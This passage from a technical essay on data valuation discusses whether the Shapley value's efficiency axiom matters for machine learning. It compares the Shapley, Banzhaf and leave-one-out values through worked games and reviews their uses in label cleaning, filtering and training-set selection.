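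Kwon and Zou's Proposition 3 extends the uniqueness result to other totals by showing that two semivalues with the same sum in every game are identical. They cite a theorem by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, but the algebra above is enough to prove it. If the sums always agree, the coefficient of U(N) must be the same for both rules, so p(n−1) must be the same too. The coefficients for the smaller coalitions then force the remaining weights to match one by one. So leave-one-out is also the only semivalue whose values always sum to the total of the losses from removing each point on its own.

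Kwon and Zou suggest that a practitioner who knew what the values should sum to would have a unique semivalue. But a budget for one project is not enough, because the practitioner would need to know the sum for every possible utility function. For example, weights of 4/7 on the empty coalition and 3/7 on the pairs give the three points values of 18, 15.7 and 8.3, which also sum to 42. If the full model scored 45 instead, the same weights would give a sum of about 45.9 rather than 45.

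Another semivalue can be scaled to the right total in each game, but the scaled values are generally no longer additive, as Jia and colleagues prove for leave-one-out values. In the three-point game, multiplying the leave-one-out values by 42/18 gives 4.7, 23.3 and 14. If a second task is added on which each point always contributes 10, its leave-one-out values are 10, 10 and 10, which already sum to the right total. Valuing the tasks separately gives point 1 a total of 14.7. Valuing them together gives leave-one-out values of 12, 20 and 16, which must be multiplied by 1.5 to reach 72, so point 1 gets 18. The rule is not linear because the scaling factor changes with the utility function.

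### Uniqueness claims that leave out efficiency

The mistaken theorem in the 2019 preprint, which leave-one-out refutes, comes from leaving efficiency off the list. From the other three properties, Ghorbani and Zou conclude that every value must have the form

$$\phi_i=C\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

for an arbitrary constant C. With C = 1, this gives 51, 48 and 27 in the three-point game, three times the Shapley values. Efficiency would set C to 1/n. It is also what justifies the binomial coefficients in the formula, and no choice of C can make up for that. The preprint also wrongly rejects leave-one-out for failing its conditions for equitable valuation.

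Their proof relies on Shapley's uniqueness theorem. Shapley's 1953 paper does have three axioms, which may explain the slip, but one of them combines two of the modern four, efficiency and the null player axiom. It says that the values of any group containing all the players who affect utility must add up to that group's utility. Applied to the full set of players, this is efficiency. Comparing groups with and without a null player shows that the null player gets 0. Later authors usually separate the two, and *Advances in Value Theory* lists efficiency first among the standard axioms.

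The published version of *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) seems to have kept the mistake. In the abstract, Ghorbani and Zou say that their measure "uniquely satisfies several natural properties of equitable data valuation". A blog summary written shortly after the conference gives the same three properties and the same arbitrary constant, and quotes a closing passage that again claims uniqueness for "three natural properties".

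In an appendix to the 2020 paper on distributional values, Ghorbani and colleagues state that symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity single out the Shapley value, this time without allowing for a constant factor. Doubling every Shapley value gives a counterexample, because the doubled values also satisfy all three axioms. They then present efficiency as an additional desirable property, although a footnote in the main text counts it among the axioms. Kwon and Zou's 2022 paper, which shares an author with both earlier works, lists all four axioms and derives the equal weighting of coalition sizes from efficiency.

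The mistake does not affect the experiments, because the algorithms estimate the real Shapley value. But it weakens the case for choosing that value over others. The three properties do not favour giving equal weight to every coalition size over any other weighting, so someone who accepts the properties but rejects efficiency needs another reason to use the Shapley value.

### Dividing a total and assessing prospects

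Game theorists had a reason to drop efficiency long before anyone applied the Shapley value to training data. Dubey and colleagues call efficiency a natural requirement when a value function describes a fair division, but they see no need for it when the function describes "the prospects of playing different roles in a game."

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, is also mainly interested in prospects. The introduction describes both purposes, distributing wealth equitably and assessing what an individual can expect from taking part, and links efficiency to the first.

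Suppose the three data points are the records of three hospitals, and each hospital wants to know how much its records would add to a shared model. No hospital knows who else will take part, so each weights the possible coalitions by how likely it thinks they are. A hospital that expects both of the others to join would use the leave-one-out value, and one that expects neither would use the utility of its own records alone. If each hospital expects to be the only participant, their estimates are 30, 20 and 10. These estimates need not sum to 42, because they describe three different situations, at most one of which can happen.

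The Shapley value can divide the 42 points or serve as a forecast. As a forecast, it suits a hospital that considers every number of other participants equally likely and, for any given number, every possible group equally likely. A hospital with better information should use other weights, and its forecast would be no worse if the hospitals' forecasts did not add up to 42 points.

This distinction explains why researchers can disagree about efficiency without making a mathematical error. Jia and colleagues wanted to divide a dataset's utility among its contributors, so the shares had to add up to the total. An engineer may instead want to predict whether a photograph will help a model while the rest of the training set can still change, and that prediction doesn't require values that add up to a fixed total.

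### Replacing efficiency with the gain-loss axiom

Other sets of axioms also single out the Shapley value without requiring a particular sum. Ezra Einy and Ori Haimanko (2011) found one for voting games, in *Characterization of the Shapley–Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*. In these games, a coalition either wins, with utility 1, or loses, with utility 0, and the Shapley value measures each voter's power. Einy and Haimanko replace efficiency with the gain-loss axiom, which requires that if one voter has more power in one game than in another, some other voter has less, by any amount.

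They keep symmetry and the dummy player axiom but adjust additivity, because adding two voting games can give a coalition a utility of 2. Their version, called transfer, combines the two games in two ways. A coalition wins the first combined game if it wins either original game, and it wins the second only if it wins both. A voter's total power across the two combined games must equal that voter's total power across the two original games.

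André Casajus (2014) extended the idea to games with any utilities in *The Shapley Value Without Efficiency and Additivity*. In that paper, the gain-loss axiom applies only when U(N) stays the same. Casajus also replaces additivity and symmetry with a single condition on pairs of players. In one version, if the difference between two players' marginal contributions to each coalition is the same in two games, the difference between their values must be the same too. The remaining axiom is the dummy player axiom.

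For semivalues, the gain-loss axiom leads back to equal size weights. If the utility of every coalition of size s rises by the same amount and nothing else changes, each point contributes more when it joins s−1 others and less, by the same amount, when it joins s others. If the weight on joining s−1 others is larger, every value rises, although the utility of the full dataset has not changed. If it is smaller, every value falls, and reversing the change would make them all rise. The axiom rules out both cases, so the two weights must be equal.

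For example, suppose that in the three-point game a better training method for small datasets adds 2 points to the accuracy of every pair, while the full model still scores 42.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 17, 16, 9 | 17, 16, 9 |
| Banzhaf | 17.5, 16.5, 9.5 | 18, 17, 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 2, 10, 6 | 0, 8, 4 |

All three points gain under the Banzhaf value and lose under leave-one-out. This is reasonable for a measure of data quality, though it would be strange for a division of fixed proceeds. The leave-one-out values fall because any two points now achieve more of the full set's performance without the third.

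These results are therefore of limited help to someone who rejects efficiency because machine learning has no total to divide. The gain-loss axiom doesn't specify the total, but under it one player can still gain value only if another loses some. That makes sense for voting power, which is relative, but it is harder to see why a training example should count as less useful because another has become more useful.

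### Using the total to estimate values

Efficiency can also help with computation, whatever one thinks of it as a principle. Jia and colleagues developed an estimator inspired by group testing, a method for finding defective items by testing them in pools instead of one at a time. It first estimates the differences between data points' Shapley values. Because efficiency fixes the sum of the values, the estimator can then use those differences to calculate each one.

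With the Shapley weights, the difference between two values is a plain average over coalition sizes. For each size s from 0 to n − 2, let Dᵢⱼ(s) be the average of U(S with i) − U(S with j) over all coalitions S of s other points. Jia and colleagues show that

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}D_{ij}(s)$$

Each test trains a model on a random coalition and records its utility. The algorithm first draws the coalition's size k, from 1 to n−1, with probability

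$$\frac{1}{Z}\left(\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}\right),\qquad Z=2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k$$

and then picks k points at random. To estimate the difference between points i and j, it adds the utilities of the tests that included i but not j, subtracts those of the tests that included j but not i, divides by the number of tests and multiplies by Z. The probabilities ensure that the expected result equals the difference in Shapley values. Very small and very large coalitions come up most often.

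In the three-point game, Z is 3 and each of the six coalitions of one or two points has a probability of 1/6. Points 1 and 2 differ in four of them. With enough tests, the estimated difference approaches

½ (30 + 32 − 20 − 40) = 1

because point 1 scores 30 alone and 32 with point 3, while point 2 scores 20 alone and 40 with point 3. The same calculation puts point 2 ahead of point 3 by 7. If point 3 has value x, the others have x + 7 and x + 8, so the sum is 3x + 15. Setting this equal to 42 gives x = 9, and the values are 17, 16 and 9. Neither the full dataset nor the empty set ever appears among the random tests. The algorithm needs U(N) only for this last step.

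With a limited number of tests, the estimated differences contain errors and may be inconsistent, so the algorithm looks for any set of values that has the right sum and matches every estimated difference to within ε/(2√n). Jia and colleagues prove that if the estimates are accurate enough, the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the resulting values is at most ε.

Group testing saves computation because each trained model provides information about every pair of points it separates. For the same guarantee, sampling random arrival orders takes on the order of n² log n utility evaluations, while group testing takes on the order of n (log n)². For a thousand points, the first expression is about 145 times the second, though constant factors also affect the actual number of evaluations. On photographs of dogs and fish, Jia and colleagues found group testing several orders of magnitude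 faster than sampling arrival orders when the dataset was large.

An error in the total changes each Shapley value only slightly. If randomness in training makes the full model score one accuracy point too high, each of a thousand Shapley values rises by a thousandth of a point. For a semivalue without efficiency, one could estimate the differences between values in a similar way with other sampling probabilities, but the utility of the full dataset would no longer determine their sum. The sum of the Banzhaf values, for instance, depends on the utilities of coalitions of many sizes, so it would have to be estimated separately.

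## The argument that only the ranking matters

Kwon and Zou and Wang and Jia each make the case against efficiency in about a paragraph. Together, their reasons form the following argument:

1. Utility in machine learning is usually a test score and not an amount of money, so the values don't have to add up to it.
2. Many tasks, such as finding bad data, use only the order of the values.
3. Multiplying all the Shapley values by a positive constant keeps their order but changes their sum, which violates efficiency.
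4. Machine learning therefore does not need efficiency.

Kwon and Zou do not explain their further remark that the required sum may be neither sensible nor verifiable.

Game theorists had already reasoned this way about other problems. Laruelle and Merlin (2002), in *Different least square values, different rankings*, consider a car dealer who wants to promote the best of three salesmen. Laruelle and Merlin see no need for the efficiency axiom because the dealer has nothing to divide. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015), on measuring the importance of nodes in a network, also drops the axiom when the goal is to measure power.

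The car dealer's problem also illustrates the main difficulty with the argument, because the dealer needs only a ranking, but the choice of rule determines who gets the promotion. Alone in the showroom, Andrew sells 2.8 cars a day, John 2.6 and Robert 1.6. John and Robert together sell 8.8, Robert and Andrew 7.2, John and Andrew 7.0, and all three 10. Andrew ranks first by sales alone. Robert ranks first by how much sales fall when one person is absent, which is 3 cars a day without him, 2.8 without John and 1.2 without Andrew. John ranks first by Shapley value, with 3.7 against 3.3 for Robert and 3 for Andrew.

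### Totals without money

Test scores are rarely money, but a total can still matter. Developers use preference data, which records the answers people preferred, to adjust a language model's behaviour. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) value sources of this data. The empty coalition is the model before training on this data, so the Shapley values add up to the whole change the training caused. One use the researchers mention is finding which sources are responsible for undesirable behaviour.

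Suppose the training raises the share of harmful answers from 2% to 8%. A developer may want to know how many of the 6 percentage points each source accounts for, and scores that add up to 9 would not show this. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* likewise gives interpretability as the benefit of efficiency in machine learning, because the values divide the overall utility among individual data points.

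In other cases the sum means nothing, as Kwon and Zou suspected. In *Comparison games and ranking of players*, Bubboloni and Moretti (2026) study problems in which people compare coalitions instead of measuring their utility. In one example, teachers judge how well groups of students work. Five teachers rate student 1 alone above the pair of students 2 and 3, three rate the pair higher, and one rates the same pair above the pair of students 1 and 2. Each group's utility is the number of judgements in its favour minus the number against it. The Shapley values of students 1, 2 and 3 are then 5/6, −2/3 and −1/6. They sum to 0, as efficiency requires, but only because no teacher compared the full group with any other. The ranking still reflects the teachers' opinions.

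The sum of the values is the easiest part to check, since it takes only the utilities of the full dataset and the empty set. However, a correct sum is little evidence that the individual values are accurate. Estimates based on random arrival orders always have the right sum, even after a single order, because the credits in every order add up to the total. A developer also can't determine by experiment whether the values should add up to the gain in accuracy.

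### Tasks that use more than the order

Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, distinguish three quantities that a data contributor might care about: the total value of a group of points, the rank of a single point, and the share of a group that survives when someone discards the lowest-valued data. Only the group total depends on the sizes of the values. Diehl and Wilson connect proposals based on rank, such as giving credit only to the top n points, with the doubts about efficiency raised by Kwon and Zou and by Wang and Jia.

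But the two papers that raised these doubts use the size of the values as well as their ranks. Kwon and Zou use data values to set the probabilities for drawing a smaller training set, and Wang and Jia use them to weight training examples. For both purposes, it matters whether one value is slightly larger than another or ten times as large. A rule that discards every point with a negative value also needs more than the order, because the order doesn't show which values are below zero.

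These tasks do not justify efficiency, because multiplying all values by a positive constant preserves their ratios and signs as well as their order. The argument against efficiency therefore holds even if more than the ranking matters, as long as a task gives the same result when all the values double. All the tasks in the previous paragraph meet this condition if the weights and probabilities depend on relative values.

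### Rescaling and reweighting

Multiplying every value by the same positive number changes their sum but not their ranking, so the ranking does not depend on the sum. But this fact cannot be used to compare the Shapley value with other semivalues. The dummy player axiom fixes the scale, so no other semivalue is a rescaled Shapley value. Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value weight coalition sizes differently from the Shapley value, which can change the ranking.

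In the three-point game, point 1 adds an average of 30, 19 and 2 when it joins zero, one and two other points. Point 2 adds 20, 18 and 10. With size weights q0, q1 and q2, the difference between their values is

$$\phi_1-\phi_2=10q_0+q_1-8q_2$$

so point 1 ranks above point 2 only if 10·q0 + q1 exceeds 8·q2. The Shapley weights of one third each satisfy this condition, since 11/3 is more than 8/3. The margin is not large. If q2 rises from 33% to 41% and the other two sizes share the rest equally, point 2 moves ahead. Point 3, by contrast, adds only 10, 11 and 6, which is less than point 2 at every size, so no semivalue can rank it above point 2.

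The Shapley and Banzhaf values always rank three points alike because both give the smallest and largest coalitions the same weight, so q0 = q2. Bubboloni and Moretti show that, in any three-player game, any two semivalues with this property differ by the same amount for every player. At one extreme, weights of ½, 0 and ½ give the three points values of 16, 15 and 8. At the other, weights of 0, 1 and 0 give 19, 18 and 11. The Shapley values of 17, 16 and 9 lie in between, with the same gaps between points.

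For larger datasets, the difference between two values depends on the weights only through sums of neighbouring weights, p(s) + p(s+1), where p(s) is the weight on each coalition of size s. Changes that preserve these sums therefore leave the ranking unchanged. One can add a small number to p(0), subtract it from p(1), add it to p(2) and so on, as long as no weight becomes negative, and all the values shift by the same amount.

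Any other change of weights reverses the order of two points in some game. A semivalue for n points has n weights, but the size weights must add up to 1, so only n − 1 are free. The harmless change accounts for one of these degrees of freedom, and the other n − 2 (998 for a thousand data points) can affect the ranking.

Bubboloni and Moretti also show that one can obtain the ranking without calculating marginal contributions. For each point, one adds up the utilities of the coalitions that contain it, weighting each coalition of size s by p(s−1) + p(s). The full dataset can have any weight, because it contains every point. Under the Banzhaf value, the other coalitions all have equal weight, so the points rank by the average utility of the coalitions that contain them. In the three-point game, these averages are 35, 34.5 and 31 for points 1, 2 and 3.

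### A game with four data points

With four data points, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can produce different rankings. One example is a game in which the empty coalition has utility 0 and the other coalitions have the following utilities.

| Size of coalition | Utilities |
|---|---|
| One point | U(1) = 16; U(2) = U(3) = U(4) = 10 |
| Two points | U(12) = U(23) = U(24) = 24; U(13) = U(14) = U(34) = 20 |
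| Three points | U(123) = U(124) = 30; U(134) = U(234) = 28 |
| All four | U(1234) = 34 |

Points 3 and 4 are interchangeable. The next table gives each point's average marginal contribution at each subset size, along with its Shapley and Banzhaf values. The Shapley value weights the four sizes equally, while the Banzhaf value gives them weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

| | Joining 0 points | Joining 1 point | Joining 2 points | Joining 3 points | Shapley | Banzhaf |
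|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 16 | 11.33 | 6.67 | 6 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Point 2 | 10 | 12 | 9.33 | 6 | 9.33 | 10 |
| Point 3 | 10 | 9.33 | 6 | 4 | 7.33 | 7.5 |
| Point 4 | 10 | 9.33 | 6 | 4 | 7.33 | 7.5 |

The Shapley value puts point 1 first and the Banzhaf value puts point 2 first. Point 1 is better alone, by 6. Point 2 is the better partner for point 3, by 4, and for point 4, also by 4. Alongside both points 3 and 4, the two are equally good. The difference between their values is therefore

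$$\phi_1-\phi_2=6\,[p(0)+p(1)]-8\,[p(1)+p(2)]$$

Under the Shapley value, the two brackets are 1/3 and 1/6, so point 1 leads point 2 by 2/3. Under the Banzhaf value, both brackets are 1/4, so point 2 leads point 1 by 1/2. Neither order is a mistake, because a developer who can afford only one data point should buy point 1, while one who already has point 3 should add point 2.

Point 2 does especially well in this game because it complements points 3 and 4. Training data more often shows diminishing returns, but the two rules can disagree in that case too. Suppose point 1 alone has a utility of 26 and each of the others 20. The pairs 12, 23 and 24 have 36 and the pairs 13, 14 and 34 have 32. The triples 123 and 124 have 40, the triples 134 and 234 have 38, and the full set has 42. Now no point adds more to a coalition than to a smaller part of it. The Shapley values of points 1 and 2 are 12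 and 11.33, while their Banzhaf values are 10.5 and 11, so the two rules still disagree about which point is better.

### Any order can have the right total

Efficiency on its own does not favour either order. In the first four-point game, the Banzhaf values add up to 34.5, but efficiency requires 34. Subtracting an eighth from each gives 9.375, 9.875, 7.375 and 7.375, which add up to 34 and still rank point 2 first. Laruelle and Merlin point out that any semivalue can be made efficient by adding or subtracting an equal amount from each value, and that this never changes the ranking.

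This adjustment breaks the null-player axiom, and multiplying all the Banzhaf values by 34/34.5 instead would break linearity. So efficiency leads to the Shapley order only together with the other three axioms. A person who cares only about the ranking can keep the Banzhaf order and still get the right total by giving up either the null-player axiom or linearity.

Laruelle and Merlin state that dividing the values by their sum also preserves the ranking, but this is true only if the sum is positive. Suppose two noisy data points have utilities of 20 and 16 alone but only 15 together. Their leave-one-out values are −1 and −5. Scaling these to add up to 15 means multiplying them by −2.5, which gives 2.5 and 12.5 and ranks the worse point higher. Adding 10.5 to each value instead gives 9.5 and 5.5, which also add up to 15 but keep the order.

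### When semivalues agree

Game theorists have studied when the choice of semivalue affects the ranking, mostly to compare measures of voting power. In a weighted majority game, each voter has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. Tomiyama proved in 1987 that the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the voters in any such game in the same order. *On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues* (Carreras and Freixas, 2008) extends the result to all regular semivalues, which give some weight to every coalition size.

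The difference formula helps explain this agreement. A voter with more votes can replace one with fewer in any coalition without turning a win into a loss. Every term in the formula is then zero or positive, so no semivalue can rank the smaller voter higher. The same reasoning applies to two training examples if replacing one with the other never lowers the model's performance, whatever else is in the training set. That might hold when a typical email replaces a badly mislabelled one, but it is much less likely for two good examples that help with different kinds of spam.

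Freixas (2009), in *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games*, found a weaker condition that applies to games with any utilities, as long as adding players never lowers them. One player only has to add at least as much as another *on average* at each coalition size. Freixas proved that all regular semivalues give the same ranking if and only if this condition orders every pair of players. The practical half of the theorem holds even when adding players can lower utility. If one data point has a higher average contribution than another at some coalition sizes and no lower one at the rest, every regular semivalue ranks it higher.

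In the four-point game, points 1 and 2 each do at least as well as points 3 and 4 at every size, and better at some. So every regular semivalue ranks points 3 and 4 at the bottom, and only the order of points 1 and 2 depends on the weights. The choice of weights therefore matters for finding the single best point but not for discarding the two worst.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values can agree on a ranking that other semivalues do not share, so checking only those two is not enough. Freixas gives an example with eight voters. If each of the other voters joins a coalition with probability one half, which gives the Banzhaf value, voter 4 has a value of 0.156 and voter 1 has 0.141. If the probability is one quarter, voter 1 ranks higher, with 0.0146 to voter 4's 0.0139.

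Saari and Sieberg (1999), in *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices*, showed that the Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank four or more players in exactly opposite orders. They also proved that, in a single 15-player game, different measures of power can produce more than a trillion of the roughly 1.3 trillion possible rankings. Laruelle and Merlin found that several semivalues can give completely different rankings even in convex games, where a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it.

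These theorems show that such games exist, but not how often real training data produces them. Some evidence from machine learning suggests that the disagreement may be milder when the task is to find wrong labels. In Kwon and Zou's experiments, correctly labelled points contributed clearly more than mislabelled ones to small coalitions, but the gap disappeared in large coalitions. If the gap closes without reversing, different weights should put the two groups in the same order on average. The order within each group could still change, which matters when selecting the best thousand examples from a large set of good ones.

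### What the argument leaves open

The best defense of the ranking view is that it only removes efficiency as a constraint. Its supporters don't have to claim that rescaling shows the Banzhaf order to be better than the Shapley order, or even the same. Wang and Jia acknowledge that without efficiency "the question remains which one of the many semivalues we should adopt". Kwon and Zou call the loss of unique weights a potential drawback. Both papers then choose weights for other reasons, mainly to limit the effect of noise on the values.

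This reply also answers the objection that new weights may change the ranking. That objection depends on the Shapley ranking being right to begin with, and without efficiency, nothing singles out the Shapley value's equal weights for each coalition size. In the four-point game, someone who rejects the axiom but prefers the Shapley order would have to explain why being 6 better alone should count for more than being 4 better in each of two pairs. The total of 34 can't justify that preference, because it is the same whichever point ranks first.

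The reply succeeds, but it narrows the conclusion. The values used for a ranking need not add up to a particular total, though this does not make every semivalue suitable. A paper that proposes new weights still needs a reason for them beyond the rescaling example.

A defender of efficiency can answer that the axiom limits the analyst's discretion. In the three-point game, the owner of point 2 would benefit from more weight on large coalitions and the owner of point 1 from more weight on small ones. An analyst who can choose the weights after seeing the utilities can therefore decide which owner benefits. The four Shapley axioms prevent this by fixing the weights in advance, though a public commitment to the Banzhaf value would offer the same protection. Diehl and Wilson add that an analyst with fixed weights can still favour some contributors through the choice of utility function.

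The defender can also point out that a company might use the same values first to clean its data and later to divide a payment among the people who supplied it. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* notes that semivalues other than the Shapley value are of limited use for sharing costs fairly, because they violate efficiency. In the four-point game, a company that used the Banzhaf value for cleaning and the Shapley value for payment would tell the owner of point 2 that this point was the best, then pay the owner of point 1 more. Using the Shapley value for both avoids this inconsistency. But the company could explain that the two values measure different things, and once it has the utilities of all the coalitions, it can calculate a second set of values without further training.

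The argument from interpretability is stronger when people will read the values as amounts. A hospital told that its records account for 9 of the 42 points of accuracy learns more than it would from being told only that it ranks third out of three. However, this advantage matters little for choosing training data. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* mentions the benefit for interpretation but also warns that an equitable score is not necessarily a good guide to selection, because a low-quality data point can have an inflated value.

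## Finding bad data and choosing training sets by rank

The case against efficiency assumes that people use data values only to rank data points. That is true when someone checks labels by hand, starting with the lowest value. Automatic filtering also needs a cutoff, and choosing a whole training set requires information about how the points interact.

### Checking labels by hand

In Ghorbani and Zou's mislabelling tests, 600 of the 3,000 emails used to train a spam filter had wrong labels, as did 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 pictures of shirts and T-shirts. The researchers went through each training set in order of value, lowest first, and counted the wrong labels they found.

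Checking 600 of the emails at random would uncover about 120 of the wrong labels, and a perfect ranking would uncover all 600. On all three datasets, following the Data Shapley order uncovered the wrong labels with the fewest checks. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well on the flower dataset but did about as well as random checking on the other two.

This task uses only the order of the values, so efficiency plays no part in it. Ghorbani and Zou repeated the test with models that passed over the training data only once. The values then add up to the performance of these cruder models, yet ranking the data by value found the wrong labels about as well as before. Later papers by Kwon and Zou and by Wang and Jia used the same kind of test for values that violate efficiency.

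Inspection also works when the ranking has some errors. If a correct label has a low value, the inspector makes one unnecessary check. The inspector can stop when further checks turn up few mistakes.

In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) show that no clean point ranks below a bad one if replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the training set. The result follows from the same substitution argument that makes the measures of voting power agree, so it applies to every semivalue. Wang, Yang and colleagues consider the condition realistic for mislabelled data and cite Kwon and Zou's measurements. Those measurements are averages, however, so some correctly labelled emails may still be less useful than some mislabelled ones.

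### Filtering out harmful data

Automatic filtering deletes points without human review, so someone must set a cutoff value. Zero is the obvious choice, because a point with a negative value lowers performance on average.

A threshold of zero relies on the null-player axiom, and efficiency cannot replace that axiom. For example, one efficient rule takes the utility of each point on its own and subtracts the same amount from each to reach the right total. If a fourth point that adds 1 to every coalition joined the three-point game, this rule would value it at −3.5, and a filter at zero would delete it. The Banzhaf values have the wrong total, but they include the correct value of 1 for this point.

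Even with the null-player axiom, the sign of a value can be a poor guide to which points to delete. Take the two noisy points from the previous section, which have utilities of 20 and 16 alone but only 15 together. Their Shapley values are 9.5 and 5.5, so a filter that deletes points with negative values keeps both, and the utility stays at 15. Their leave-one-out values are −1 and −5, so the same filter deletes both and leaves no data. The best choice is to delete only the lower-ranked point, which raises the utility to 20. Both methods rank the points correctly, and an engineer could find the right cutoff by testing each one on validation data.

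Raising the baseline, the score with no training data, lowers every Shapley value equally, which keeps their order but can turn small positive values negative.

Ghorbani and Zou used the zero threshold in an experiment on classifying skin lesions. They collected 1,155 training images with a Google image search and valued them by how well models trained on them classified images that experts had taken and labelled. After they deleted the images with negative values and weighted the rest in proportion to their values, accuracy on new expert images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the deletions from that of the weights.

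Namba, Horiguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Thresholding Data Shapley for Data Cleansing Using Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed a faster way to filter. A filter needs to know only which side of the threshold each point is on, so precise values for points far from the threshold waste computing time. Their method treats each data point like a slot machine with an unknown average payout. One play measures the point's marginal contribution in a random arrival order, and the average over many plays approaches its Shapley value. The next play goes to the point with the smallest

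$$B_i=\sqrt{T_i}\,\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\tau|+\varepsilon\bigr)$$

where Tᵢ is the number of plays so far, φ̂ᵢ is the average so far, τ is the threshold and ε is a margin of error. Points that are close to the threshold or have had few plays therefore get more of them.

For classification, Namba and colleagues set τ to −0.01 and ε to 0.01. With enough plays, the basic method will very probably flag every point with a value of −0.02 or less and keep every point with a value of at least 0. This guarantee is loose for a large dataset. One of their models reached 82.5% accuracy with 1,000 training images, so by efficiency the average Shapley value was below 0.001. An image with a value of −0.02 would do over twenty times as much harm as the average image does good.

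They chose how many points to delete by testing different numbers on validation data. On a dataset of 1,000 abalone, a kind of shellfish, they reduced a decision tree's average error from 1.739 to 1.678 in 9 seconds. Ordinary Data Shapley took 200 seconds to reach 1.684. Their method ranked the worst points less accurately, but the order mattered little if the filter deleted all of them. With a neural network, both methods brought the error close to its lowest after 200 to 250 deletions, but only ordinary Data Shapley got it that low with 100.

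Namba and colleagues also ignored coalitions of fewer than 100 points (900 for two of the models), because tiny training sets can give erratic results. Averaging over only the larger coalitions gives a different semivalue, which does not satisfy efficiency. With the same computing time, this restriction reduced the error for all five regression models they tried, though by less than the variation between runs.

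### One order for every size

Data selection looks for the set of m points with the highest utility. Top-m selection instead finds the set whose values have the largest sum. In the three-point game, this can go wrong:

| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Points 1 and 2 | 33 | 36 |
| Points 1 and 3 | 26 | 32 |
| Points 2 and 3 | 25 | 40 |

Top-2 selection chooses points 1 and 2, whose utility of 36 equals the average for a random pair. The best pair has the smallest sum of values. Efficiency doesn't prevent this, because it makes the sum match the utility only for the full dataset. For the sums to match on every subset, each point's contribution would have to be the same for every coalition it joins, and then all semivalues would give it the same value anyway.

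Leave-one-out does find the best pair in this game. A point's leave-one-out value is what the full dataset loses when that point is deleted, so deleting the point with the lowest value always leaves the best set of n − 1 points. But leave-one-out ranks point 2 first, although point 1 is the best single point. No ranking can select both the best single point and the best pair here, because top-m selection always keeps the points it chose for a smaller set, and the best single point is not in the best pair.

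Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, therefore look for the order with the highest average utility over all set sizes. In the three-point game, adding the points in the order 1, 2, 3 gives utilities of 30, 36 and 42, an average of 36. The order 2, 3, 1 gives 20, 40 and 42, an average of 34. By this standard the Shapley order is the best available, even though its first two points are not the best pair.

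Finding the best order exactly requires computing the utility of every subset, so it is feasible only for very small datasets. Chi and colleagues tested eight datasets and found that the best existing method for each, which for one dataset was random selection, fell between 8% and 24% short of the optimal order's average accuracy.

They also measured how well the sum of a subset's values, plus the best constant for each rule, predicts the subset's accuracy. The average error was 0.303 for the Banzhaf value and 1.145 for the Shapley value, although only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so an average error above 1 suggests noisy or badly scaled estimates as well as a difference between the rules. The Banzhaf value also has an advantage if the test subsets are random, because it gives the best linear fit when all subsets are equally likely.

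### Different utilities with the same values

Wang and colleagues prove that no method of using the Shapley values can solve the problem for every utility function. They consider an engineer who knows only the Shapley values and has to judge whether set A has a lower utility than set B, using any procedure, including a random one.

Wang and colleagues score a procedure by adding two probabilities. The first is its lowest chance of a correct answer among all utility functions for which A is at least as good as B, and the second is its lowest chance among those for which A is worse. Tossing a coin scores ½ + ½ = 1. They prove that no procedure can score more than 1 for any two different sets A and B, as long as neither is empty or the full dataset.

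The proof uses the fact that many utility functions have the same Shapley values. In the three-point game, add 6 to the utilities of point 2 alone, point 3 alone, points 1 and 2, and points 1 and 3. Point 2 now contributes 6 more when it arrives before point 3 and 6 less when it arrives after, so its average does not change. The same is true of point 3 with the roles reversed, and point 1's contribution does not change in any order. The Shapley values are still 17, 16 and 9 and still add up to 42, but the best pair is now points 1 and 2, whose utility is 42, compared with 40 for points 2 and 3.

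*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* goes further with a family of three-point games in which every Shapley value is 0 but the utilities of the three pairs can be any numbers. By linearity, adding one of these games to another three-point game does not change the other game's Shapley values. With three points, the Shapley values alone therefore give no information about which pair is best.

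A more realistic example from Wang and colleagues has three organisations and a validation set with three equal parts, A, B and C. In one case, each organisation has the training data for a different part. In the other, organisations 1 and 2 both have the data for A and B, and organisation 3 has the data for C. Every organisation has a Shapley value of one third in both cases. In the first case, any two organisations together reach an accuracy of two thirds. In the second, organisations 1 and 3 reach 100%, but organisations 1 and 2 reach only two thirds.

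The theorem needs at least three data points. With two, the difference between their Shapley values equals the difference between what each point achieves alone. Wang and colleagues extend the result to the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, except that leave-one-out values do determine which set is better when both sets contain n − 1 points.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, and it covers utility functions that no learning algorithm would produce. It rules out a general guarantee for top-m selection but doesn't show that top-m selection usually fails.

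### When top-m selection works

Wang and colleagues also identify utility functions for which top-m selection always finds the best set. They call them monotonically transformed modular functions:

$$U(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr)$$

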